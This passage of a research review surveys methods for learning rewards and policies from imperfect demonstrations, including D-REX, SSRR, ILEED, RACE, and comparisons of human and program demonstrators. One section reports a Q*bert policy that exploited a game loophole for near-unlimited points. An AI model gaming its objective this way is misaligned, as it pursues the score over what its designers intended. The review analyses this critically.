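Chen and colleagues also added noise during AIRL training to make the first reward more accurate for noisy behaviour. They then measured how well the final rewards correlated with the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the training runs, they tested both methods on runs from a noisy clone and from the modified AIRL.

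| Task | D-REX, clone's runs | SSRR, clone's runs | D-REX, AIRL runs | SSRR, AIRL runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The reward learned by the standard version of D-REX, shown in the first column of figures, had almost no correlation with the true reward in Hopper. The problem was the clone's runs rather than D-REX's loss, because SSRR did equally badly with those runs and both methods did well with the AIRL runs. In Ant, however, the loss made a large difference when the methods used the AIRL runs.

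Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 in Hopper and 3,944 in Ant, from demonstrations that averaged between 1,085 and 1,157. Policies trained on D-REX's rewards scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 in the same three tasks. The researchers also used SSRR to teach a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the sigmoid was responsible. In their workshop paper, *Aux-AIRL*, they replaced it with a straight line, a quadratic curve and an exponential curve. In Hopper, the line and the exponential curve led to higher average returns than the sigmoid. In HalfCheetah, the sigmoid had the highest average, but the results varied too much between runs to show which was best.

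Cui and colleagues then picked the curves by hand instead of fitting them. With a straight line from 1 at no noise to 0 at full noise, the HalfCheetah policy averaged 4,947, more than four times the demonstrator's return. The policy trained with the fitted sigmoid averaged 1,149. But when they removed the noise curve and trained the new reward to match AIRL's scores, the policies did worse than the demonstrator in both tasks. They concluded that these methods can surpass the demonstrator mainly because they force the reward to fall as noise increases, and that the exact shape of the curve is not critical.

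They built this idea into a simpler method, Aux-AIRL, which adds a penalty to AIRL when noisy behaviour scores as high as behaviour without noise. It earned 2,192 in HalfCheetah and 1,454 in Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL. They note that all their tasks reward running faster, which makes it easy to extrapolate from slow runs to fast ones.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* that the size of the gap between noise levels can still be useful. They assume that the difference in return between two runs is roughly proportional to the difference between the policies that produced them. For two noisy versions of the same clone, that policy difference is proportional to the gap in noise. Their network learns both to rank runs and to represent those with similar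 noise levels similarly. It also takes several steps as input at once instead of scoring each state separately. In HalfCheetah, the full method averaged 4,956, compared with 1,898 without the part that uses the noise gaps.

This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' conclusion. A hand-picked straight line also makes the learned return fall in proportion to the noise, and led to nearly the same HalfCheetah score. So the size of the noise gap may help even if a precise curve does not.

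Both groups also reran SSRR, and Li and colleagues reran D-REX. Their averages over three runs were mostly lower than those Chen and colleagues had reported for rewards selected by how closely they matched the true reward.

| Task | Method | Chen and colleagues' results | 2021 rerun | 2023 rerun |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | Average demonstration | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,129 |
| HalfCheetah | D-REX | 1,619 | – | 1,724 |
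| HalfCheetah | SSRR | 2,853 | 1,149 | 1,991 |
| Hopper | Average demonstration | 1,130 | 1,130 | 1,305 |
| Hopper | D-REX | 1,574 | – | 1,316 |
| Hopper | SSRR | 3,298 | 1,917 | 1,477 |

Average scores still exceed the demonstrations, but sometimes only slightly. Li and colleagues tested six Atari games, and D-REX's average score beat the best demonstration in three of them, while their own method's beat it in five. They could not get meaningful Atari results from SSRR.

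The 2021 reruns also show that a reward can correlate well with the true one and still train a bad policy. In Cui and colleagues' three HalfCheetah runs with the fitted sigmoid, the correlations were all between 0.95 and 0.98, but the returns were 1,727, 2,419 and −699. The −699 run had a correlation of 0.969, higher than that of the 2,419 run. Its policy may have learned behaviour unlike the runs used to measure the correlation, or the training itself may have failed.

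In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) apply noise to the reward instead. They assume that demonstrators misjudge rewards by random amounts drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. If a person adds an independent error of this kind to the value of each option and picks the highest total, their choices follow the noisily rational formula exactly. Huo and colleagues use the model to weight some comparisons more than others. They also prove a theorem about surpassing the demonstrations. Unlike Brown and colleagues' theorem, it does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

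### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When a dataset comes from many people, knowing who produced each run can partly replace a ranking. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called ILEED that estimates people's skill and a good policy together. It models a person's choice in state s as

P(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n,

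where π* is the ideal policy, n is the number of actions and ρ is the person's skill in that state, from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1 the person follows the ideal policy, and at ρ = 0 they pick at random.

Suppose one player picks the better of two moves 90% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time. A clone trained on equal amounts of data from both would pick it 75% of the time. If the ideal policy always picks the better move, the model assigns the first player a skill of 0.8 and the second a skill of 0.2. The learned policy then always picks the better move, so it outplays both players.

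The same data could also come from an ideal policy that picks the move only 90% of the time, with the first player at a skill of 1 and the second at 0.25. Beliaev and colleagues prove that a learner can resolve this ambiguity under certain conditions if it already knows which skills each state requires and those skills overlap between states. More demonstrators make the conditions easier to meet.

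Because skill can vary from state to state, ILEED can also combine people's strengths. If one person is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, the learned policy can follow each of them at the task they do well. In tests on a simulated grid world, and on robot control and chess endgames with human data, ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. The average improvement was 7% and the largest was 60%. ILEED learns a policy directly, without inferring a reward, and needs no simulator.

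Like D-REX, ILEED can go wrong when demonstrators do worse than chance. If they all usually pick the worse of two moves, ILEED treats that move as the better one.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to learned rewards and allow for one kind of systematic error. In their method, IRLEED, each demonstrator i acts as though the feature weights were θ + ε_i, where θ is the true weights and ε_i is that person's bias. Each demonstrator also has their own β, which measures how consistently they choose. The algorithm searches for the values of θ, ε and β that make all the recorded behaviour most likely. More consistent demonstrators have more influence on θ.

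Suppose speed and gentleness each have a true weight of 1. A hasty person acts as though the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, and a cautious person as though they were 0.5 and 1.5. The biases are opposite, so the learner can recover the true weights by averaging. But if both people are hasty, the average also puts too much weight on speed.

More data from the same people would not solve this problem. The probability of their behaviour depends only on β_i(θ + ε_i), so a bias that everyone shares looks the same as a difference in the true weights θ. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the true θ is one of several values that fit the data equally well. IRLEED can therefore correct biases that differ between people, but not one that they all share.

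Other methods attach a confidence score to each demonstration or action and give more weight to the better ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out that these scores usually have to come from an oracle that already knows which demonstrations are good, and that this is hard to arrange. If one person is best in every state, weighting can at most make the clone resemble that person. It can surpass the best demonstrator only if different people are best in different states, or if the learner also removes random errors.

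An algorithm can learn from failures if someone labels them. Brown and colleagues describe a method by Shiarlis and colleagues that learns a reward from labelled successes and failures by matching the features of the successes and avoiding those of the failures. An earlier method, by Grollman and Billard, used only failures, but a person had to sort them into those that overshot the target and those that undershot it. Even if the novice reaching for the cup never succeeded, the method could infer from the two groups that the right movement lies between them.

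### Putting the criticism into words

A ranking or a confidence score shows that one run is better than another, but not what went wrong. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a short written critique to every recorded action. Each critique describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. For a robot pushing two blocks, it might specify which block to approach next and which way to move.

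A program, not a person, assembles these critiques from stock phrases, using measurements such as the distance to an object and rules that the researchers designed for each task. The researchers train a small language model to predict the critique from the state and the action. A policy learning from expert demonstrations incurs a penalty whenever its action makes the expert's critique less likely, under the language model, than the expert's own action would. The imperfect demonstrations help teach the language model to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

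Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for five of them. The first column is for a clone trained only on the expert data. The other columns show results when the same kind of feedback is added as a single score, a set of categories, or language.

| Task | Clone | Single score | Categories | Language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweeping a block | 76.0 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
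| Closing a box | 54.8 | 63.6 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 47.2 |
| Hammering a nail | 96.0 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 99.2 |
| Moving a ball | 70.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Language did better than a single score in all five tasks. It didn't always do better than categories, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from separating progress, quality and direction rather than from the words. In the ball-moving task, a rival method that selected useful parts of the imperfect data and cloned them reached 80.8%, well above the language method.

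The critiques had to be accurate. When the researchers shuffled them between actions in the box task, success fell to 55.6%, about the same as for the plain clone. Critiques by o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, did no better, at 55.2%. They matched the researchers' program on how to correct the movement only 18.8% of the time. A larger captioning model raised the result to 61.6%. Newer models may write better critiques, but in these tests the useful information came largely from rules that people had written for each task.

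The main tests also assumed that the learner knew which demonstrations came from an expert. Yang and colleagues dropped this assumption in a further test, where they counted a stretch of actions as expert data if its critiques were consistently positive. In the box task, with a loose filter that let through mostly non-expert data, the language method succeeded 71.3% of the time and a plain clone 50.0%. With a strict filter, the rates were 94.0% and 84.7%.

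The method learns no reward and is designed to match the expert. The penalty disappears once the policy's actions fit the expert's critiques as well as the expert's own actions do, so training doesn't push the policy to surpass the expert. Focused satisficing, which is designed to surpass the expert, beat the best demonstration in only a minority of its tests. The noise-based methods have stronger results on this measure. Averaged across runs, Li and colleagues' policy earned about 4.4 times the average demonstration's return in HalfCheetah and 1.6 times in Hopper, and it beat the best demonstration in both.

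## Why are most tests run in simulators, and what can they show?

So far, almost all results in which a policy beat its best demonstration come from simulators, programs that calculate how a game or robot responds to each action. A simulator can also calculate the true reward, which researchers hide from the learner but use to score the finished policy.

Outside a simulator, there is usually no single score for how well a task was done. When Chen and colleagues used SSRR to teach a robot arm a table-tennis stroke, they filmed the ball and measured how fast it travelled and how sharply it dropped, which indicates topspin. Both are sensible measures of a good stroke, but they do not show how much speed a player would give up for more spin.

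Practice is also faster and takes less work in a simulator. Brown and colleagues trained each Atari policy on 50 million frames, which would take more than nine days of nonstop play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. With a real robot, someone would have to supervise the practice, repair any damage and reset the scene after each attempt.

Simulators also make it practical to test policies many times. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks. They tested each policy 20 times during training, with 50 episodes (complete attempts at the task) per test, for a total of more than 10 million episodes. By contrast, in *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tested 60 policies on a real robot arm with 30 trials each, or 1,800 in total. Thirty trials give only a rough estimate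 of a policy's success rate. A policy that truly succeeds half the time has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 40% or above 60%.

An experimenter can also choose how skilled the demonstrator is, usually by training a program on the true reward and stopping early. Chen and colleagues stopped after 36,000 training steps in HalfCheetah, 90,000 in Hopper and 650,000 in Ant, which gave them demonstrators with similar scores. They also let training continue to get much better runs, which they used to check whether the learned reward was still accurate beyond the demonstrations. A person who is already doing their best can't provide the better runs this check requires.

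These demonstrator programs pursue exactly the score the experimenter will use to judge the learner, whereas a person playing the same game may also want to finish soon or try something new.

### Who demonstrates, and where

Either a person or a program can give demonstrations, whether in a simulator or in the real world. For example, a person can play a simulated game, and a program can operate a real robot. The table gives an example of each combination.

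| | Simulated world | Physical world |
|---|---|---|
| **Program demonstrates** | Partly trained agents play Atari games for T-REX | A trained policy operates a robot arm, and Kim, Nah and Lee use its successful runs to judge other versions of the policy |
| **Person demonstrates** | Novices play Atari games, and Brown and colleagues give the recordings to T-REX | A person guides a robot arm through table-tennis strokes for SSRR |

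A simulator provides a score and allows more practice than a physical robot does, whether the demonstrator is a person or a program. If the demonstrator is a program, the experimenter can control its skill and mistakes, both in a simulator and on a robot. Replacing the program with people in the same simulator therefore tests whether a method can cope with human mistakes. Moving to a physical robot tests whether the method can cope with less practice and no score.

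If a method needs ranked demonstrations, who or what ranks them is a separate choice. When Brown and colleagues gave T-REX the novices' games, which contained human mistakes, they ranked them by each player's score and so did not test the method with human judgements of quality.

### The main test beds

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, best known in this field for its walking robots. Three of these, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, earn reward for moving forward quickly, minus a small penalty for the force used in their joints. In the Atari games, the learner sees the screen and the true reward is the number of points. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists both among the field's established suites.

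Gridworlds are small mazes in which the learner moves from square to square. In MiniGrid, a popular collection, a typical task is to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, sometimes while avoiding lava. A computer can often calculate the best possible policy for a small grid, so researchers can measure how far a learner falls short of it as well as whether the learner beats the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues, for example, reported scores as a percentage of the maximum.

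Researchers have also built tests specifically for reward learning and imitation. *DERAIL* (2020) presents a set of small diagnostic tasks that each isolate one ability, which makes it easier to find out why an algorithm fails. Its results were highly sensitive to the details of each algorithm's implementation. A related package, seals, contains modified versions of standard tasks such as Hopper. MAGICAL, also from 2020, tests whether a policy has learned the goal or only the details of the demonstrations. A simulated robot pushes coloured shapes, and the tests change the shapes' colours, types or positions.

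MineRL BASALT, a competition first held in 2021, uses tasks in the video game Minecraft that have no programmed reward, such as finding a cave or building a house that suits its village. People watch recordings of two attempts and judge which is better. This is closer to the situation reward learning is meant for, where people can recognise a good result but nobody has written a formula for it. But every comparison takes a person's time, so a study as large as Hussenot and colleagues' would be impractical.

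The older test beds are still in use. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests its method on nine MiniGrid tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah and Hopper. The 2025 work on focused satisficing used the same two robots. Recent robotics papers also test more delicate skills. Kim, Nah and Lee used eight tasks from DexMimicGen, in which simulated robots use two arms to pour, sort cans or assemble parts.

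### When staying alive is enough

In the standard versions of Hopper and Ant, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Suppose a learned reward is 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot does. A robot that falls at step 100 collects 50, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 500. This reward contains no information from the demonstrations, but it still trains the robot not to fall.

In Hopper, staying upright is nearly the whole task. Chen and colleagues point out that the robot cannot stand still or hop backwards, so it has to hop forward to stay up. They add that the true return is almost proportional to the length of the run, so any constant positive reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one. They therefore stopped runs from ending early in Hopper and Ant, in both training and testing.

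*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) took the same precaution, having found that the end of an episode reveals information about the task even when the reward is hidden. It hid the ends of Atari games from the learner and replaced early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty that the learner had to discover. *imitation* (2022), a paper on a software library, explains that the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker also continue after a fall.

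A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect and encourages the learner to end the episode as soon as possible. If reaching the goal is the only way to end it, a reward of −1 at every step will train the learner to go there. But if stepping into lava also ends the episode, and the lava is nearer, the learner will choose the lava. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) therefore proposes testing algorithms in gridworlds with several possible endings.

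Brown and colleagues trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every step. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, it earned between 73% and 77% of D-REX's score and beat the best demonstration. D-REX beat the best demonstration in six Atari games, including these three, so in half of the six a learner could have beaten the best demonstration without seeing any demonstrations.

The comparison also casts doubt on one of T-REX's results. Brown and colleagues converted T-REX's learned reward for Atari to a number between 0 and 1, so it too was always positive and favoured long games. In Beam Rider, T-REX scored 3,335.7, while an agent trained on the reward of 1 per step scored 5,583.5 with the same training algorithm and number of frames. The ranked demonstrations may therefore have added nothing useful in that game. T-REX scored higher than the constant reward in the other six games that both papers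 tested.

The researchers did not run this check on the robots, so it is unclear how much of D-REX's gain in Hopper came from staying upright. HalfCheetah does not have this problem because its episodes never end early.

### The Q\*bert loophole

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. D-REX averaged 22,543.8 points, compared with 850 for the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues explain that its policy exploited a known loophole that allows an almost unlimited score.

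One such game can dominate an average. D-REX's reported average improvement over the best Atari demonstrations is 39% without Q\*bert, but would be about 398% with it. Even the 39% is hard to interpret, because it includes D-REX's loss in Pong as a fall of 168%. Without either game, the average gain is 81%.

If the true reward is the number of points, the policy that uses the loophole is better. But points are the true reward only because the experimenter decided that they are what the player wants. Someone who enjoys clearing the pyramid might not consider endless points from a loophole an improvement. High scores in Q\*bert are also weak evidence that a learner has inferred anything from the demonstrations, since the reward of 1 per step led to 17,073.75 points.

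### Choices that relied on the true score

Reinforcement learning involves chance, so the same reward can produce a good policy in one training run and a poor one in the next. Brown and colleagues used the true score to pick the best of three runs for Atari and for the robots in the D-REX paper. If run scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of three will average about 117. Someone who cannot see the true score cannot pick the best run this way and should expect 100.

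This may partly explain why D-REX looked weaker when Li and colleagues reran it and averaged the runs, although their set-up may also have differed in other ways.

Chen and colleagues also selected among rewards. They learned five with each method and trained a policy only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. Nobody could calculate those correlations outside a simulator. D-REX had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the scores themselves. SSRR's five correlations were close together, with standard deviations of 0.025 or less, so the selected reward was not much more accurate than the others. But they trained no policies on the other four, so how much the selection affected the returns is unknown.

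The true score can also influence a method's design. For example, scores of zero in Enduro led Brown and colleagues to stop using short clips. On a task without a score, they would have had to notice the failure by watching the policy.

Brown and colleagues also helped T-REX's walking robots by adding MuJoCo's standard penalty for joint force to the learned reward, so the reward learned from demonstrations did not have to discourage wasteful movements. The penalty alone did not make the robots walk, so they still needed the learned reward. This help is also a less serious objection than the others, because an engineer could write the same penalty for a real robot without knowing the rest of the true reward.

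### Tuning without the true reward

Researchers must choose a learning algorithm's settings, such as how much to adjust the network after each batch of data. They commonly try many combinations and keep the one whose policy earns the highest true return. Hussenot and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of imitation, because anyone with the true reward could train a policy on it directly.

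To measure how much difference this makes, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each of three imitation methods, on five walking tasks and four tasks for a simulated robot hand. They then drew 25 combinations at random, as a researcher with a limited budget might, used some measure to pick the best resulting policy, and checked its true return. They repeated this 100 times for each method and task.

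When Hussenot and colleagues selected by true return, all three methods could match or beat the expert demonstrator on almost every task. Behavioural cloning did significantly better than the expert at turning a pen to a target angle. They attribute this to the selection, because the methods only try to mimic the expert. This is a reason to distrust small margins over a demonstrator in any study that used the true return to choose its settings or policies.

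The best measure for choosing a policy without the true reward was the difference between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations. Policies chosen this way earned about as much as the expert on average. Comparing the policy's actions with the expert's was less reliable, and choosing by the return under the learned reward was usually worse still. In one of the methods, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so returns from different runs are not on the same scale.

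Using settings from tasks with a known reward also worked less well. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, one method scored 1.10 on a simulated humanoid when Hussenot and colleagues tuned it on that task. With settings tuned on one of the other eight tasks, it scored between 0.06 and 0.31.

Hussenot and colleagues' best measure is poorly suited to surpassing a demonstrator because it tends to favour policies that pass through states similar to those in the demonstrations. A robot that runs three times as fast as the one in the recordings would score worse because it passes through different states. They used expert demonstrations and list suboptimal ones among the harder cases that will need new measures.

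Later work has kept looking for substitutes for the true reward. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the policy's return by the expert's, both measured under the same learned reward, so that errors affecting both might cancel out. However, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still tuned its algorithms on the true reward.

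Kim, Nah and Lee's method, RACE, chooses between versions of a policy saved at different points in training. Instead of running real trials, researchers usually measure how far each version's actions differ from those in demonstrations it was not trained on. This measure treats all errors alike, although a robot can recover from some and not from others. In one simulated task, Kim, Nah and Lee added small random errors throughout, and success fell by 4 percentage points. When they concentrated the errors at critical moments, such as aligning a lid with a box, success fell by 40 points, although the average squared error was almost the same.

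RACE gives each predicted action a score from 0 to 1. It allows more deviation where successful demonstrations vary, and gives no extra credit for copying more closely than that. It then multiplies the scores as the run proceeds, so an early mistake lowers every later result. If four actions score 1, 1, 0.2 and 1, the running products are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.6, while the original scores average 0.8.

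On the real robot arm, ranking versions of a relatively small policy by prediction error roughly reversed the correct order, while RACE's ranking agreed well with their success rates. For a large pretrained policy, prediction error was moderately informative, but RACE was better. In simulation, RACE's average correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.69 when the researchers used the same settings for every task.

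RACE still needs successful demonstrations, and a policy with a much better technique could differ too much from them to score well. When all the demonstrations are poor, the practical alternative is for people to watch the trained policies and choose between them, as Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004. This takes time and depends on the viewers' judgement, but it does not penalise a policy for differing from the demonstrator.

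### Which results hold up

HalfCheetah provides the strongest evidence among the robots. The robot gets no extra reward for surviving, and T-REX's results are averages over five training runs rather than the best run. Trained with T-REX on the weakest demonstrations, the robot travelled nearly four times as far as in the best of those demonstrations, and results varied little between trials. The joint-force penalty cannot explain this, because it gives the robot no reason to move.

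The strongest Atari result is in Enduro, where rewarding survival alone failed completely but T-REX scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration. That score is the best of three runs, so it shows that a learned reward can lead to play this good, but the other two runs may have failed. Other gains are less certain. In Seaquest, D-REX's best run beat the best demonstration by only 11%, so its typical run may not have beaten it at all.

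The failures are more convincing than the successes, because nearly all these advantages help the learner. In Hero, T-REX scored zero in all three attempts, even with a perfectly accurate ranking.

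## How do real human demonstrations differ from simulated ones?

Most of the tests in simulators also used programs as demonstrators, and these usually make mistakes because their training is unfinished. People, by contrast, hesitate, lose concentration, follow habits and stop when they think they have done enough. A few research groups have run the same methods on the same tasks with both kinds of demonstration to find out how much this difference matters.

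### One simulated hand, two kinds of demonstrator

The largest comparison is in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). It studies methods such as GAIL and AIRL, which train two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability, D, that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. The policy earns more reward when D is higher, so it learns behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

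The researchers varied more than 50 details of these methods and trained over 500,000 agents. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step, to make the tasks harder. Most tasks had demonstrations only from a trained program. Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, also had recordings of a human operator. Because the best value of one setting can depend on the others, the researchers chose all the settings at random and compared scores near the top of the range, roughly what the best of 13 random attempts would achieve.

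AIRL's formula for turning D into a reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), usually did best with program demonstrations, but GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D), did better with human ones. The two formulas differ mainly in how they treat behaviour that the demonstrator never showed.

| D | GAIL's reward | AIRL's reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

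GAIL's reward never falls below zero, whereas AIRL's penalty grows without limit as D approaches zero. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a limited penalty helps with human data because the policy may be unable to match a person exactly. A survival bonus cannot explain the result, since every policy run on these two tasks lasted exactly 200 steps.

Showing the discriminator both states and actions usually helped with program demonstrations, but with human demonstrations it was better to leave the actions out. Human data also needed more regularisation (measures that stop the discriminator from memorising its examples) and a smaller discriminator that learned more slowly. The researchers infer that a discriminator picks up a person's quirks more easily than a program's. Regularisation made little or no difference on four of the walking tasks, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, so someone who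 tested only on those could easily have concluded that it was unnecessary.

They offer several reasons for the differences:

- People pause. A person who stops to think before acting produces many recorded steps of doing nothing and only one of the action that matters.
- The same person may do different things in the same state, so the average of their actions may be something they would never do.
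- A person's next action can depend on what happened earlier, and not just on the current state.
- The operator decided when the task was finished. Some recordings were shorter than the policy's 200 steps and others were longer, so the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed.

The operator also seems to have pursued a slightly different goal from the one the score measures. The score for the door task is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop a little earlier. Some hammer recordings scored so low that the researchers suspect the operator failed.

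They warn that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Some of the causes may also be specific to these recordings, because the operator could end a run and the policy could not. But the study undermines the assumption that a method tuned on demonstrations from programs will also be well tuned for demonstrations from people. That matters for SSRR because its first step is to learn a reward with AIRL.

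### People of different skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six algorithms on recordings of a simulated robot arm. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In the harder Square task, it fits a square nut onto a rod. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control, and six operators of varying skill recorded another 300. The researchers also collected runs from a program at many stages of its training, but only for Can and an easier lifting task, because the program never learned the others.

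The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of the algorithms. The clone with memory uses recent steps as well as the current one. BCQ is a form of reinforcement learning that works from recordings, without practice. It uses a signal that marks completed tasks to learn which actions lead to success, and it stays close to actions in the data.

| Task and demonstrator | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ |
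|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Can, program | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| Can, one experienced person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Can, six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| Can, two least experienced people | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 |
| Square, one experienced person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Square, six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
| Square, two least experienced people | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |

On Can, BCQ was the best of the three with the program's data and the worst with every set of human data. A researcher who had only the program's runs would have picked the wrong algorithm for learning from people. CQL, a similar algorithm, didn't follow this pattern. It succeeded 1.3% of the time on Can with the program's runs and 38% with the experienced operator's.

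The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human mistakes. The program's data mixed good runs with runs from early in its training, so it differed from the human data in quality, as well as in the number of runs. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore added a simpler test. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which the arm tossed the can out of the bin. An algorithm given the outcome of each run should be able to tell these apart. BCQ still reached only 44.7%, while the plain clone, which copied successes and failures alike, reached 64.0%.

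Memory helped much more with human data. It raised the clone's success by 4 points when the clone was trained on the program's Can runs, by 14 points with the six people's runs, and by 35 points with those of the two least experienced people. In a long task with two robot arms, it raised success from 17.3% to 71.3% with the experienced operator's demonstrations. This fits the suggestion that people act on what has just happened, whereas the program chose each action from the current state alone. The noisily rational formula also leaves out what has just happened, since it computes the probability of an action from the current state. If a novice approaches the cup slowly because the last attempt knocked it over, a learner using that formula may infer that the novice values slowness.

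Poor human demonstrations could still be useful. On Square, the clone with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time when it learned from the two best operators, and 73.3% when the researchers added 100 demonstrations from the two least experienced. The same addition lowered the plain clone's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%.

None of these six algorithms infers what the demonstrator wants. In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) tested a method that estimates a reward on both kinds of data. Like SSRR, it fits a reward to scored runs, but it scores them by coordination instead of noise level, on the theory that skilled movement follows a few simple patterns across the joints. Standing still is also a simple pattern, so the score includes a term that favours movement. The learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, and the resulting policies did better than clones on program-generated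 walking data and on the six operators' Can and Square data. This is encouraging, but the human and program-generated data came from different tasks, so the results can't show how much harder the human data were to learn from.

### When a program's successes teach less

Unlike the evidence so far, a recent comparison suggests that human data can be easier to learn from than simulated data. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One version learned from 50 human demonstrations per task, and another from 50 successful runs by a scripted controller that knew the exact position of every object. A language model revised the controller's plan whenever it failed.

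The researchers trained one version of the model on demonstrations from a program and another on demonstrations from people. Both versions had the same training budget and number of demonstrations, with starting positions drawn from the same distribution. Across three groups of simulated tasks, the version that learned from the program succeeded 56.7% of the time, and the version that learned from people succeeded 97.7%. This 41-point gap is too large to be due to chance, given 50 trials on each of 29 tasks.

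Kingetsu and colleagues looked for the cause in one of the three groups, where the rates were 55.3% and 97.8%. In a typical run, the program commanded the arm at or near its limit in 15.8% of frames, compared with 2.7% for people, and its movements were much jerkier. The pretrained model also predicted the program's actions less accurately before any training on them. The program's runs of a given task differed from one another about as much as the human runs did, so variety was not the problem.

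The researchers then limited the program's speed and rotation to levels measured in people and collected a new set of runs. The extreme commands disappeared, as did about two-thirds of the difference in jerkiness, and the model's initial prediction error fell slightly below its error on human data. Success rose only to 60.2%, closing 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap.

Abrupt movement may therefore explain a small part of the gap, but even that is uncertain because the slower runs were also 24% longer. The rest could come from the shape of the paths or the way the program gripped objects. The program always grasped objects from above, and in another group of tasks the gap was concentrated on three box-shaped objects that were awkward to grasp that way. The program also used exact positions that the trained model had to estimate from images, which might make its actions harder to imitate. The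 experiment does not separate these possibilities.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task nearly closed the gap. Afterwards, the version that began with the program's runs succeeded 96.0% of the time, and the version that began with human runs succeeded 97.4%. The second version's vertical movements had become less like a person's, so success did not require moving like a person. The reward was the simulator's own success signal, so it is unknown whether a reward inferred from either set of recordings would have worked as well.

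Whether people or programs give better demonstrations depends on the program and on how people demonstrate. *Working Backwards* (2023) describes a robot that learns to place objects by reversing recordings of itself picking them up. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded about 20% more often than policies trained on runs in which a person guided the arm by hand. The researchers suspect the human runs were of lower quality.

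Human demonstrations can lead to different results depending on the controls people use. In *TouchBridge* (2026), people either performed tasks with their own hands, which the researchers converted into robot movements, or operated the robot remotely. With 60 demonstrations per task from each source and identical training, the policies succeeded 72.5% and 77.5% of the time, respectively. A study that compares a person using a joystick with a program that commands the joints directly therefore changes both the demonstrator and the controls.

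### Simulated judges

Methods such as T-REX also need someone to judge which runs are better, and researchers often simulate that person too. The simplest simulated judge always prefers the run with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of less perfect judges, each of which compares two short clips and differs from the perfect judge in one way:

- a noisy judge follows the exponential formula with β = 1;
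- a mistaken judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- a short-sighted judge gives more weight to the end of a clip;
- one judge skips pairs in which neither clip is any good;
- another calls two clips equal when their returns are close.

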